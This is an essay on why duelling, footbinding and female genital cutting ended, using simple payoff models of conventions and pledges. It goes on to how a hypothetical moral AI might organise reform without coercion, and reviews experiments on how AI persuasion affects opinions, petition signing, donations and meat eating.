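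People had been arguing against duelling for centuries. In the early seventeenth century Francis Bacon said it rested on "a false conceit of honour". Clergymen called it a sin, and the law treated killing a man in a duel as murder. When the Commons debated duelling in 1844, the MP who seconded Turner's motion thought hardly any member would deny that it was evil.

A simple formula shows why such arguments achieved so little. Let *L* be the standing a man loses by refusing a challenge, *q* his chance of dying if he fights, *D* how much he minds dying, and *m*, as before, how much it bothers him to act against his conscience. He fights if

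*L* > *q* × *D* + *m*.

Suppose *L* is 30, *q* is 0.2, *D* is 100 and *m* is 2. Then *qD* + *m* is 22, which is less than *L*, so he fights. If a powerful sermon raises *m* to 5, the total is 25 and he still fights. If *L* instead fell to 20, he would refuse, even with his conscience unchanged.

### How duels became safer

In Shoemaker's sample of London duels, more than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died, and another quarter were wounded. Pistols replaced swords during the eighteenth century, and the share who died fell by about two-thirds. Morton's *Incredible things you never knew about duelling* gives a similar rate for 1785 to 1845. About one in five recorded pistol duels was fatal, so about a tenth of the participants died if each fatal duel killed one man. Turner, however, counted 91 deaths in 172 duels under George III, more than a quarter of the participants. People were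 more likely to record a duel if somebody died, so all these figures are probably too high, and Turner's may be the least representative.

Early pistols were inaccurate, but duels stayed relatively safe as the weapons improved. Shoemaker attributes this mainly to changes in how men fought. Gentlemen had often worn swords and could draw them during a quarrel. They did not usually carry duelling pistols, so somebody had to fetch them, and the duel typically took place early the next morning, which gave the men time to calm down and sober up.

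The delay also gave their seconds, the friends who accompanied them, a chance to settle the dispute. In the seventeenth century seconds had often joined the fighting, but by the late eighteenth their main job was to prevent it or stop it early. Some secretly loaded the pistols with too little powder, or with no ball. Duellists considered it bad form to practise beforehand or take careful aim, and they rejected rifled barrels, which were more accurate. In 72 of 78 sampled duels, the duellists fired no more than two shots each. When the prime minister, William Pitt, fought the MP George Tierney in 1798, Pitt fired his second shot into the air, and the seconds declared that both men had behaved with perfect honour.

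A duellist now proved himself by standing still while someone shot at him, and he didn't have to win, which may have helped the custom survive. If *q* in the formula falls from 0.2 to 0.07, the right-hand side falls from 22 to 9, so even a man who would lose only 10 by refusing will fight. Shoemaker also thinks the lower death rate arguably helped duelling flourish. Greater safety therefore can't explain why duelling ended.

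### Class, pistols and manners

Appiah describes the end of British duelling as a moral revolution, a radical change in what a whole society practises and accepts as right. He thinks the arguments against duelling were already familiar, and that what changed was its connection with honour. Fighting a duel had shown that a man was a gentleman. When businessmen and tradesmen began to fight duels too, duelling no longer set gentlemen apart. Newspapers and cartoonists also made duellists look absurd. Eventually a gentleman could no longer defend his honour by duelling.

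Hopster and colleagues add that pistols made this possible. Fencing took years of training, which aristocrats often received in their youth, whereas a man could learn to fire a pistol quickly. Pistols were also easier for people outside the aristocracy to obtain. In one of Shoemaker's cases, a Captain Jasper challenged Joseph Brice in a coffee house, and they fought with pistols because Brice said he neither wore a sword nor knew how to use one.

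There is plenty of evidence of mockery. *Killing with Courtesy* traces a running joke in *The Times* about duelling tailors. In 1786 the paper reported that two tailors had met in Hyde Park to fight over a woman, and in 1791 it printed exactly the same story. Another report described two Irish hairdressers fighting with pistols that their seconds had loaded with half-boiled potatoes. But newspapers were printing such jokes more than fifty years before duelling ended, so ridicule must have worked very slowly or only in combination with other causes.

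The claim about class is harder to establish. Shoemaker found that the share of middle-class duellists in London rose during the eighteenth century, but the great majority were still noblemen, gentry or military officers. He also found no sign that the few merchants and bankers who fought had changed the custom. Hopster and colleagues reply that his own figures show outsiders taking up duelling. His sample ends in 1800, so a larger influx could have come later. Lawyers, however, were giving up the practice. *Killing with Courtesy* records five duels involving lawyers between 1790 and 1794 but firm evidence of only seven between 1800 and 1840.

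The historians Donna Andrew and James Kelly also think the middle class played a large role in ending duelling, but by rejecting aristocratic ideas of honour, whereas Appiah argues that middle-class men devalued the duel by copying it. Both could have happened, since some merchants fought duels while others signed petitions against them, but evidence that the middle class disapproved of duelling does not show that its members fought duels.

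Shoemaker prefers an explanation based on manners. During the eighteenth century gentlemen came to think that a man should control his anger and consider other people's feelings. Many also came to see honour as a matter of conscience, and those who still wanted to defend their names publicly could go to court or write to the newspapers. One quarrel that began in a playhouse led to a court case, a duel, a brawl and at least two more court cases before one of the men told *The Times* he would leave the matter to the public's judgement.

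This better explains why duels became calmer than why they stopped. A man who stood silently at ten paces and fired on a signal showed the self-control that the new manners demanded. A lawsuit could replace a duel only if other gentlemen considered it an honourable response. Bulkley had an official alternative in 1785, and his colleagues punished him for choosing it.

### What the courts and the army contributed

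Until the 1840s the criminal law did little to stop duelling. By Turner's count, those 91 deaths led to two executions. Regimental Rogue's *Duelling in the Army* points out that magistrates came from the same class as the duellists. Juries did not want to hang a man who had followed the rules of honour. Turner and Lord Howick, a former Secretary at War, wanted a milder penalty that juries would impose.

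The army's rules had not worked either. Even before 1844, its Articles of War made sending a challenge, or taunting a man who refused one, grounds for dismissal, and declared that refusing was no disgrace. According to Hansard, Sir Henry Hardinge, the Secretary at War, read these rules to the Commons in March 1844 as proof that nobody forced officers to fight. But he admitted that an officer who was slow to resent an insult might be shunned until he had to leave the regiment. A year earlier, the army had dismissed an officer after a court-martial convicted him of submitting to being called a liar and a scoundrel. Howick thought that such charges in effect punished men for not fighting. Hardinge replied that the officer should have asked for an inquiry, as Bulkley had.

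In 1843 Lieutenant Munro killed his brother-in-law, Colonel Fawcett, in a duel, and the government refused Fawcett's widow a pension. The Spectator's *A Law Impossible to Obey* ridiculed ministers for trying to "discourage" duelling without abolishing it. A challenge to the decision failed in the Commons, but The Spectator reported that it led ministers to read out new Articles of War. The new Articles approved of officers who apologised for an insult or accepted an apology.

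The pension rule seems to have had more effect than its severity would suggest. An officer could now refuse a challenge by saying that he had to think of his wife. Shoemaker cites the historian Antony Simpson, who was struck by how quickly men used this excuse and concluded that many had disliked duelling all along. In the formula, the rule lowered *L* because a man who refused might now be a responsible husband rather than a coward. But it worked by threatening to impoverish widows, who had done nothing wrong.

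Respected officers were already making it easier to refuse a duel, because it was hard to accuse them of cowardice. An anti-duelling association founded in 1842 soon had 349 members, including 13 admirals and 67 field officers.

Duelling did not stop at once. In 1845 a marine officer killed a man in a duel near Gosport, and a jury acquitted the officer. Duels in England were almost unknown after the early 1850s, but parts of the old code survived. In 1862 a court-martial acquitted a Captain Robertson, whose fellow officers had tried to drive him out of the regiment for failing to challenge a man who insulted him.

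### France and Germany

Duelling lasted much longer on the Continent, even though several of the supposed causes of its end in Britain were present there too. *The death of honour* (Hopton, 2021) reports that the French fought as many as 500 duels a year until 1914. Journalists and politicians took part, so the duel had spread well beyond the old aristocracy. The press mocked it, and Mark Twain joked that the chief danger of a French duel was catching cold in the early morning air. Duels were rarely fatal in France or Italy. *Killing with Courtesy* cites a count of 3,918 duels in Italy between 1879 and 1899, which caused only 20 deaths.

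German duellists used pistols, and more of them died. The historian Ute Frevert shows in *Men of Honour* (1995) that educated middle-class Germans took up duelling partly because it marked them as socially superior to shopkeepers and workers. Their participation therefore helped to keep duelling respectable.

Pistols, middle-class duellists and ridicule were therefore not enough to end duelling. Appiah could reply that they mattered in Britain because duelling there was closely tied to aristocratic rank, while French republicans treated honour as something any male citizen could defend. That is plausible, but his explanation would then depend on how a particular society understood honour and might not apply elsewhere.

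The British and German armies also treated honour differently. In 1874 the German emperor Wilhelm I told his officers that he would not tolerate any officer who did not know how to defend his honour. Thirty years earlier, the British army had begun to praise officers who apologised. The two countries differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that the British reform mattered because it changed what the army, an important part of a gentleman's honour world, officially respected.

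### What an outside reformer could do

A moral AI that tried to end duelling with better arguments would mostly tell people what they already knew. It would have to change how other gentlemen judged a man who refused to fight. That is difficult for an outsider, because a gentleman accused of cowardice would gain little from a machine's good opinion and much more from an admiral's.

The AI could help the admirals find allies, design a fair way of settling insults, and persuade the army to stop punishing officers who didn't fight. None of this requires a threat. It might still be slow, since more than two centuries passed between Bacon's criticism and the end of duelling. The British change was partly coercive, because the threat of dismissal and the loss of pensions accompanied the change in opinion.

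Ridicule might work faster, but it can also be a form of pressure. Bulkley's fellow officers coerced him by making their company conditional on his fighting, which left him worse off than if they had left him alone. An AI that threatened to make a laughing stock of anyone who fought a duel would be coercing people in the same way, though for a better purpose. Joking about duelling in general is not a threat, but if the AI made a policy of humiliating every duellist, people would soon understand the penalty without being told. A far more capable AI could also damage a man's name much more than one newspaper can, because it could write most of the jokes that a whole country read.

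It also matters why a joke is funny. The potato story makes a fair point, because a bullet has no more bearing than a potato on which man was right. But the jokes about tailors rely on readers looking down on tailors. If Appiah is right, such snobbery helped to end duelling, but a moral AI should not encourage contempt for one group to reform another.

Even fair jokes about duelling could hurt the wrong people if the AI told them too early. While gentlemen still despised anyone who refused a duel, such jokes would have meant that a man like Colonel Thomas was shamed whether he fought or refused. The AI should therefore help make refusal respectable before it mocks men who fight.

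## Conventions and the end of footbinding

A gentleman who refused a duel risked his own standing, while a Chinese mother who left her daughter's feet unbound believed she was risking the girl's chance of marrying.

Binding usually began when a girl was between five and eight. Her mother bent the four smaller toes under the sole, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night. The ideal was a foot about four inches long. A milder form bent the toes but left the arch unbroken. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analyses a survey in which about a quarter of more than 4,000 women with bound feet remembered infections, a figure that excludes girls who died young.

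Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), quote an eighty-year-old woman from Shaanxi whose mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field when she was seven. Her mother told her that her feet were too big and nobody would want her, made her walk home, and sat her down to spin thread. She later spun for other people, who paid her in money or bread. Marriage and work, the two main explanations for the custom, both appear in her story, and scholars disagree about which mattered more.

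Footbinding began around the tenth century, apparently among palace dancers, and spread down through society. By 1835 between half and four-fifths of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place, according to *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996). Bossen and Gates put the total for the nineteenth century at nearly 200 million women, though they admit this involves a lot of guesswork.

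Footbinding then ended quickly in some places. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls whose families bound their feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Inland villages often took longer. In Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips's data on about 7,500 inland women, most born between 1905 and 1942, 57% had had their feet bound at some time.

### Why no family could stop alone

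A convention is a practice each person follows because enough others do, so anyone who gives it up alone ends up worse off. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that footbinding was a convention of the marriage market. In 1865 the missionary Justus Doolittle reported that some Chinese people thought binding useless but followed the practice to secure a proper marriage.

Suppose a marriage is worth 10 to a family, and the pain and illness from binding subtract 3. A family that binds gets 7, because everyone will accept its daughter. A family that doesn't bind gets 10 times the share of families that accept natural feet. If that share is 20%, not binding is worth only 2. Not binding is better only when the share is above 70%. A whole town could dislike footbinding and still practice it, as long as each family expected the others to insist on it.

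In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The missionaries took the idea from Americans who pledged to give up alcohol. Within a group like this, 100% of families accept natural feet, so members get 10 instead of 7 even if everyone outside still demands binding.

The group can be small, but not tiny. A girl with five possible husbands will probably make a worse match than a girl with five hundred, and if the best match inside the group is worth only 6, her parents would do better to bind her feet. Once that match is worth more than 7, families have reason to stay in the group, and each new family gives the others more choice.

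The promise about sons also reduces what outsiders gain from binding. If reformers accept brides with either natural or bound feet, binding always yields 7. If they refuse brides with bound feet, a family that binds its daughter's feet loses the reformers' sons as potential husbands.

| Share accepting natural feet | Not binding | Binding, if reformers accept all brides | Binding, if reformers refuse bound feet |
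|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 20% | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 35% | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 70% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 7 | −3 |

With refusal, the tipping point falls from 70% to 35%. Beyond it, even families that never joined do better to stop.

Campaigners also taught people about the harm binding did and pointed out that the rest of the world did not practice it. If parents came to put the harm of binding at 5 instead of 3, the tipping point with refusal would fall further, to 25%. But until enough families gave up binding, the lessons might not change anyone's behavior. Mackie advises reformers to measure attitudes, because a campaign can be close to success while every girl still has bound feet.

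The arithmetic does not account for the delay between binding and marriage. A mother had to decide whether to bind her daughter's feet when the girl was about six, but she would not learn whether the other families had kept their promises until her daughter was ready to marry, perhaps twelve years later. By then it would be too late to start binding. Families needed a lot of trust in one another, which may be why the first pledges came from church congregations.

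### Factory cloth, national shame and bans

Western women founded the Natural Foot Society for the Chinese elite in 1895, and a Chinese society that began in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie credits these campaigns with ending footbinding and doubts that modernisation in general did it. Parents lost control of their children's marriages only over several decades. Doolittle had also thought that poverty was the main reason more families didn't bind their daughters' feet, so growing prosperity should have spread the practice.

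The timing fits Mackie's account, but 300,000 people were less than 0.1 percent of China's population. They could have tipped some local marriage markets, which could then have tipped neighbouring ones, but they seem less likely to have reached most villages. Hill Gates told Mackie that the village women she interviewed almost never remembered any campaign against footbinding.

Gates and Laurel Bossen think that binding survived because it kept young girls sitting still at work. Their teams interviewed about 1,800 elderly women and found that binding lasted longest where families could still profit from making cloth at home. Once cheap factory thread and cloth arrived, families had less reason to keep a girl at the spinning wheel. Bossen told CNN (2017) that the image of these women as idle sexual trophies was "a grave distortion of history".

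Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found some support for this. In one survey, girls who made goods for sale were 1.24 times as likely as other girls to have had their feet bound. In another, from Sichuan, they were 1.05 times as likely. Both differences are small, and the first was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test. In the first survey, having a mother with bound feet was a stronger predictor.

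They also cite earlier research which found that, for most rural women, bound feet made no significant difference to whether they married or how well. Parents could still have kept the convention going if they mistakenly believed that binding helped their daughters marry. But women kept this belief after the practice had ended, and Mackie's account doesn't explain that very well.

The two explanations can work together. If a girl with bound feet earns her family an extra 2 by spinning, binding yields 9, and the tipping point without refusal is 90%. When factories make her thread worthless, the tipping point drops to 70%, and a campaign that would have failed earlier may succeed. *Some Economics of Foot-Binding*, a post by the Conversable Economist (2019), quotes a model in which bound feet also became less of an advantage in competing for a successful husband. This happened because in 1905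 the government abolished the civil service examinations that had let talented men rise, and because girls gradually gained opportunities of their own.

Appiah gives more weight to national honour. Educated Chinese men came to believe that footbinding made foreigners despise their country, and in 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei used this argument to persuade the emperor to ban it. Shame could explain why the elite turned against a custom it had long admired, but it explains less about why people gave up the custom in villages where nobody cared what foreigners thought.

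Bans had a poor record. The Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665, with frightening penalties, and again in 1847, but both bans failed. The emperor's ban of 1898 did not last, though the government restored it in 1905. The new republic banned footbinding again in 1912, and later rulers sent soldiers or inspectors to fine families. Women often unbound their feet to avoid the fine and bound them again afterwards. Women who had heard of a ban as girls were just as likely to have had their feet bound as women who had not, although what a girl had heard is only indirect evidence of what her parents knew.

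Taiwan is the best evidence on the other side. Japan's colonial government banned footbinding there in 1915 and enforced the ban through neighbourhood groups whose members were held responsible for one another. The practice soon collapsed. Taiwan also gives Mackie some support, because 99.6% of the women who had ever had bound feet were Hoklo, according to Taipei Times (2019). Their Hakka neighbours, who were also Chinese, did not bind girls' feet. Because each group mostly married within itself, the two could easily keep different conventions.

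Pledges and shame probably mattered most in the cities, and cheap cloth in the villages. Nobody has separated their effects from those of the bans, so footbinding is not a clear example of a practice that ended without coercion.

### Genital cutting in Senegal and Sudan

Mackie's real aim was to find a way to end female genital cutting, in which someone removes or injures part of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons. The most severe form, infibulation, also involves sewing the wound nearly closed. It can cause lifelong pain, infertility and death in childbirth. Some women who have been cut defend the practice as part of becoming a woman, and the anthropologist Fuambai Ahmadu objects to outsiders treating all its forms as mutilation. Cutting a child who can't consent is much harder to defend.

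People seemed to feel trapped. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, about three-fifths thought female genital cutting should end, but 66% of the women and half of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. Mackie told UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10* that parents cut their daughters because they love them and "will stop because they love them".

In 1997 women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda publicly gave up cutting after taking classes with Tostan, a non-profit that teaches villagers about health and human rights. A local religious leader, Demba Diawara, pointed out that families in his village married into other villages, so the villages would all have to decide together. He walked from one to the next, and in 1998 thirteen villages made a joint declaration. Mackie was delighted to learn that the villagers, none of whom had read his article, had reinvented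 the pledge.

Nafissatou Diop and Ian Askew (2009) compared 20 villages in Tostan's programme with 20 others. Mothers in the programme villages reported less cutting of young daughters than before, whether or not they had attended the classes, while mothers in the other villages reported no such fall. A 2008 UNICEF evaluation found that cutting was less than half as common in participating villages as in similar villages outside the programme. These results are encouraging, but the villages were not assigned at random. Senegal had also made cutting a crime in 1999, so mothers who had publicly promised to stop had good reason to hide any further cutting.

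Efferson, Vogt and colleagues studied female genital cutting in Sudan without relying on mothers' answers. In the state of Gezira, families usually have a girl cut before she starts school at six, and put henna on her feet when they do. For *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, the manuscript of a 2015 article in *Science*, the researchers photographed the feet of girls starting school in 45 communities, because henna stays on the toenails for weeks. Doctors also asked the girls about it during a routine examination.

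The rates of cutting across communities were spread out with no gap between high and low, and only one community reached 100%. If cutting were a simple marriage convention, nearly every family in a community would do it or nearly none would, as at the top and bottom of the table above. In every community, some families said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and others said they wouldn't. Families that cut and families that didn't were often next-door neighbors.

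This rules out the simple model for these communities, unless many of them were partway through a change. But if families differ in how much they value cutting, a community can settle at an intermediate rate even though neighbours influence one another. Marc Bellemare, Lindsey Novak and Tara Steinmetz (2015) found large differences of this kind in West Africa, where differences between individuals and households accounted for an average of 87% of the variation in women's support for the practice.

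Marriage may also not be the main reward for female genital cutting. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues (2011) found that in Senegal and the Gambia, cutting mattered more for a young woman's acceptance by older women than for her marriage prospects. A pledge by possible husbands would do little to change that, so the older women would have to join it too.

Vogt told the University of Zurich that public declarations may simply bring together families who were already inclined to stop. But Efferson acknowledged to Dewedar, a reporter for SciDev.Net, that the Sudanese study did not test any programme. The study casts doubt on one explanation of Tostan's success, but does not show how much cutting the programme prevented.

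### Tipping points in experiments

Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) produced tipping points in a much simpler setting. Online groups of 20 to 30 people repeatedly played a game in pairs. Both players saw a photograph of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different one. Most of the others switched to the new name only when these newcomers made up about a quarter or more of the group.

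The tipping point is not always 25%. People don't care which name they give a stranger's face, and a mismatch costs them a few cents, whereas a mismatch in the marriage market could ruin a daughter's future. In the worked example, the tipping point ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on how burdensome binding was and whether reformers refused brides with bound feet.

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) ran an experiment closer to the problem of harmful customs. Players' preferences gradually turned against an established choice, but anyone who switched early lost money for failing to match the others. The researchers used the size of that loss to predict whether a group would abandon the established choice, and were right 96% of the time. Groups often kept it even when they could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set the penalty too high.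 They were more likely to change when players had a common understanding of what everyone would gain.

Identity can prevent a group from tipping to a new convention. Around the 2020 American elections, Sönke Ehret and colleagues (2022) had people play a similar game with either neutral labels or partisan images. The payoffs were the same, but groups with neutral labels moved quickly to a new convention, while those with partisan images remained in costly disagreement. If a moral AI became the public face of a campaign, refusing to change could become a way to show loyalty to humans.

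### What an AI could organise

A moral AI could start by finding out how many people privately want to stop, since they often don't know about one another. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Correcting the mistake raised the share who signed their wives up for a job service from 23% to 32%. An AI could run such surveys everywhere and publish only the totals, so no family would expose itself by answering.

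It could also collect conditional promises. Suppose that 100 families marry among themselves:

- 10 would stop if at least 10 families did;
- 30 would stop if at least 40 did;
- 40 would stop if at least 70 did;
- 20 would never stop.

A campaign that recruits in stages stalls at 40 families, because the next ones won't stop footbinding until 70 have. If the AI privately asks each family how many others would have to stop before it would, it can find that 80 would stop if they did so together. No family has to go first, because each promise takes effect only if enough others make it.

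Whom the AI recruits also matters. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) used models to show that recruiting the most willing families can be a poor strategy, because many of them would have stopped anyway and the families left behind are the hardest to persuade. The AI might do more good by focusing on families who are hesitant but well connected.

Neighbours can see whether a girl's feet are bound, so it is easy to check that families keep their promises. Checking for genital cutting would mean examining girls, which is itself a serious intrusion. Henna showed which girls had been cut in Gezira only because parents had no reason to hide it. A better approach might be to reduce what a family loses if others break their promises. The AI could promise a home, an education and an income to any young woman whose marriage prospects suffered because she was uncut. If that promise were worth more than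 7 to her family, they could safely stop cutting even if nobody else did, and the AI would seldom have to pay if most others then stopped too.

### Pressure on families who hold out

A successful pledge leaves outsiders worse off than if the society had never existed. In the table, if half of all families refuse brides with bound feet, a family that binds gets a payoff of 2 instead of 7. These families have not lost anything they were owed, because nobody is entitled to marry a particular man.

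That does not by itself make the pledge coercive. Customers who stop buying a newspaper may ruin it without threatening the publisher. The members have their own reason to reserve their sons for one another's daughters, who might otherwise find no husbands. But if an AI told a family that it would recruit every eligible man in the district to the pledge unless they stopped binding, that would be coercive even if all the men were happy to join. The AI would be threatening to make the family worse off than if it had left them alone.

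Pressure that has nothing to do with protecting members' daughters is also suspect. Villagers might refuse to trade with a family that still binds or cuts, or stop it from using the well. If the AI organised such a boycott to make the family give in, it would be coercing the family through other people. The AI should also make sure that families can decline to join without their neighbours finding out, since a promise made out of fear of them is hardly voluntary.

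A pledge can also punish the victims. In one village in northern Sudan, families switched from infibulation to a less severe form of cutting around 1969. An anthropologist later found a group of infibulated women there who were still unmarried, though their younger sisters and cousins had married. A society that refused every bride with bound feet would likewise have left women unmarried because of what their mothers did. The AI should ask members to refuse only brides whose feet were bound after the pledge began. A mother deciding about a six-year-old would still face the same pressure not to bind her feet, and older girls whose feet were already bound would keep their chance of marrying.

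Even after a successful pledge, some families may continue cutting because they think their religion requires it or because they value it for its own sake. They would do so even if every neighbour stopped. Their daughters need protection as much as anyone else's, but changing the marriage market won't protect them. Either their parents would have to change their minds or someone would have to use coercion.

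## What persuasion by AI can change

Parents who would keep cutting their daughters even if every neighbour stopped might still change their minds if someone gave them good enough reasons. Current AI systems are persuasive, and experiments with them give some idea of what a moral AI could achieve by argument.

Persuasion can change what someone believes, lead them to act once, or change how they behave from then on. A single act can end some wrongs. A slaveholder who signs a deed of freedom cannot easily take it back when his resolve fades. But someone who gives up meat has to make the choice again at nearly every meal, so persuading her for a week achieves little.

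### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

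The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. There were also 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still won:

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
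|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The AI also converted more opponents than humans did. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

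The AI seems to have won by writing more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted the change in opinion, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

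Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so they cannot be sure that the claims made the difference. But these AI systems were evidently no better than a coached debater at choosing what to say in fifty words. A moral AI might be much better, though the experiment gives no direct evidence about that.

### Signing and giving

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

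*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or the treatment of breeding pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate page. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

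The conversations also led more people to sign the petitions, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions most and raised signing least, though still by 16.2 points. The version that raised signing most, by 23.7 points, let the AI combine facts with other techniques, including appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel if they did nothing.

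This is weaker evidence than it may appear that opinions and actions are unrelated, because with only eight versions, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the effects on signing were all within 7.5 points of one another. A safer conclusion is that the best way to change someone's mind may not be the best way to get them to act.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who already did. Many of the extra signatures therefore came from sympathetic people who needed prompting to sign. A moral AI would also have to change what opponents do, and this would often be much harder for them than signing a petition about pigs, which doesn't require anyone to stop eating pork.

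### How long a changed mind lasts

The most encouraging evidence that persuasion by AI can last comes from Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI then answered those reasons with evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. But Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

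Changes in opinions about policy seem to fade faster. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had an AI encourage Americans to take a more moderate view of military support for Ukraine. The conversations reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points, and some of the effect remained a month later in a follow-up survey disguised as an unrelated study. But he instructed the control group's chatbot to make people more confident in their existing opinions, which may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

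Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared an AI, paid human persuaders and a written list of the same arguments. Each reduced polarisation by about 10 points, with no significant difference between them. None had a significant effect on how much money people gave to someone who disagreed with them.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from their comparison of AI with expert humans. On the policy questions, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People from the charity experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

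Changes in belief in conspiracy theories may not last as well as the first trial suggests, because it stopped at two months. But these beliefs may also be easier to change permanently than views on immigration, since decisive evidence can refute a factual claim, while news and friends keep influencing those views. Moral beliefs could resemble either kind. A person who learns that animals suffer more than she thought has learned a fact, but she still has to decide how much that suffering matters.

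Each of these results comes from a single short conversation. A moral AI could talk to someone every week for years, but nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

### Arguments about meat

People disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, but the topic is a useful test of moral persuasion because researchers can compare what people believe with what they eat. Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, had 101 people talk briefly with ChatGPT. Afterwards they felt less committed to eating meat and were less inclined to think it necessary or natural, but they found it just as normal and nice as before. The study compared each person's answers before and after the chat, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers wanted. It did not measure what they ate.

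Studies that did measure eating have mostly found small effects. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants in total. The studies tested ways to reduce consumption, including leaflets, films, lectures and changes to menus. Each study measured consumption at least a day after the intervention began, often by asking people what they had eaten.

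On average, they reduced consumption by 0.07 standard deviations. Suppose people eat meat at ten meals a week, with a standard deviation of four meals. A reduction of 0.07 then means about one fewer of these meals every three and a half weeks. Appeals to animal welfare reduced consumption by only 0.03, or about one meal every eight weeks. After a correction for journals' preference for positive results, the overall average fell to 0.01 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Faunalytics, in *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy*, estimates from the uncorrected figure that campaigners would have to approach about 50 people to get one to cut down.

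Attempts to reduce only red and processed meat did better, at 0.25, but people may have switched to chicken or fish. That could be worse for animals, because a cow yields far more meat than a chicken.

The true average may be somewhat higher than Green and colleagues found. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praised their openness about data but objected that they had excluded small studies and guessed some effect sizes. When Green and colleagues added studies that narrowly missed their standards, the average rose to 0.20. But many of the large effects in those studies came from small samples, or from measurements taken immediately, before people could compensate by eating more meat later. The stricter figure is probably closer to the lasting effect. It covers studies available by the end of 2023, so it is weak evidence about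 conversations with current AI systems.

University teaching has had clearer effects. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 Californian students into two groups. One read a ten-page philosophical argument against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a short campaign film. The other did the same kind of work on giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

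The researchers measured behavior using 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of each group's larger purchases contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students whose class was about meat and stayed at 52% among the others. This contradicted Schwitzgebel's prediction of no detectable effect, while the other two researchers had predicted a substantial one. In a second test, the students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and only 10% of those who used them in either group chose a meal without meat or fish.

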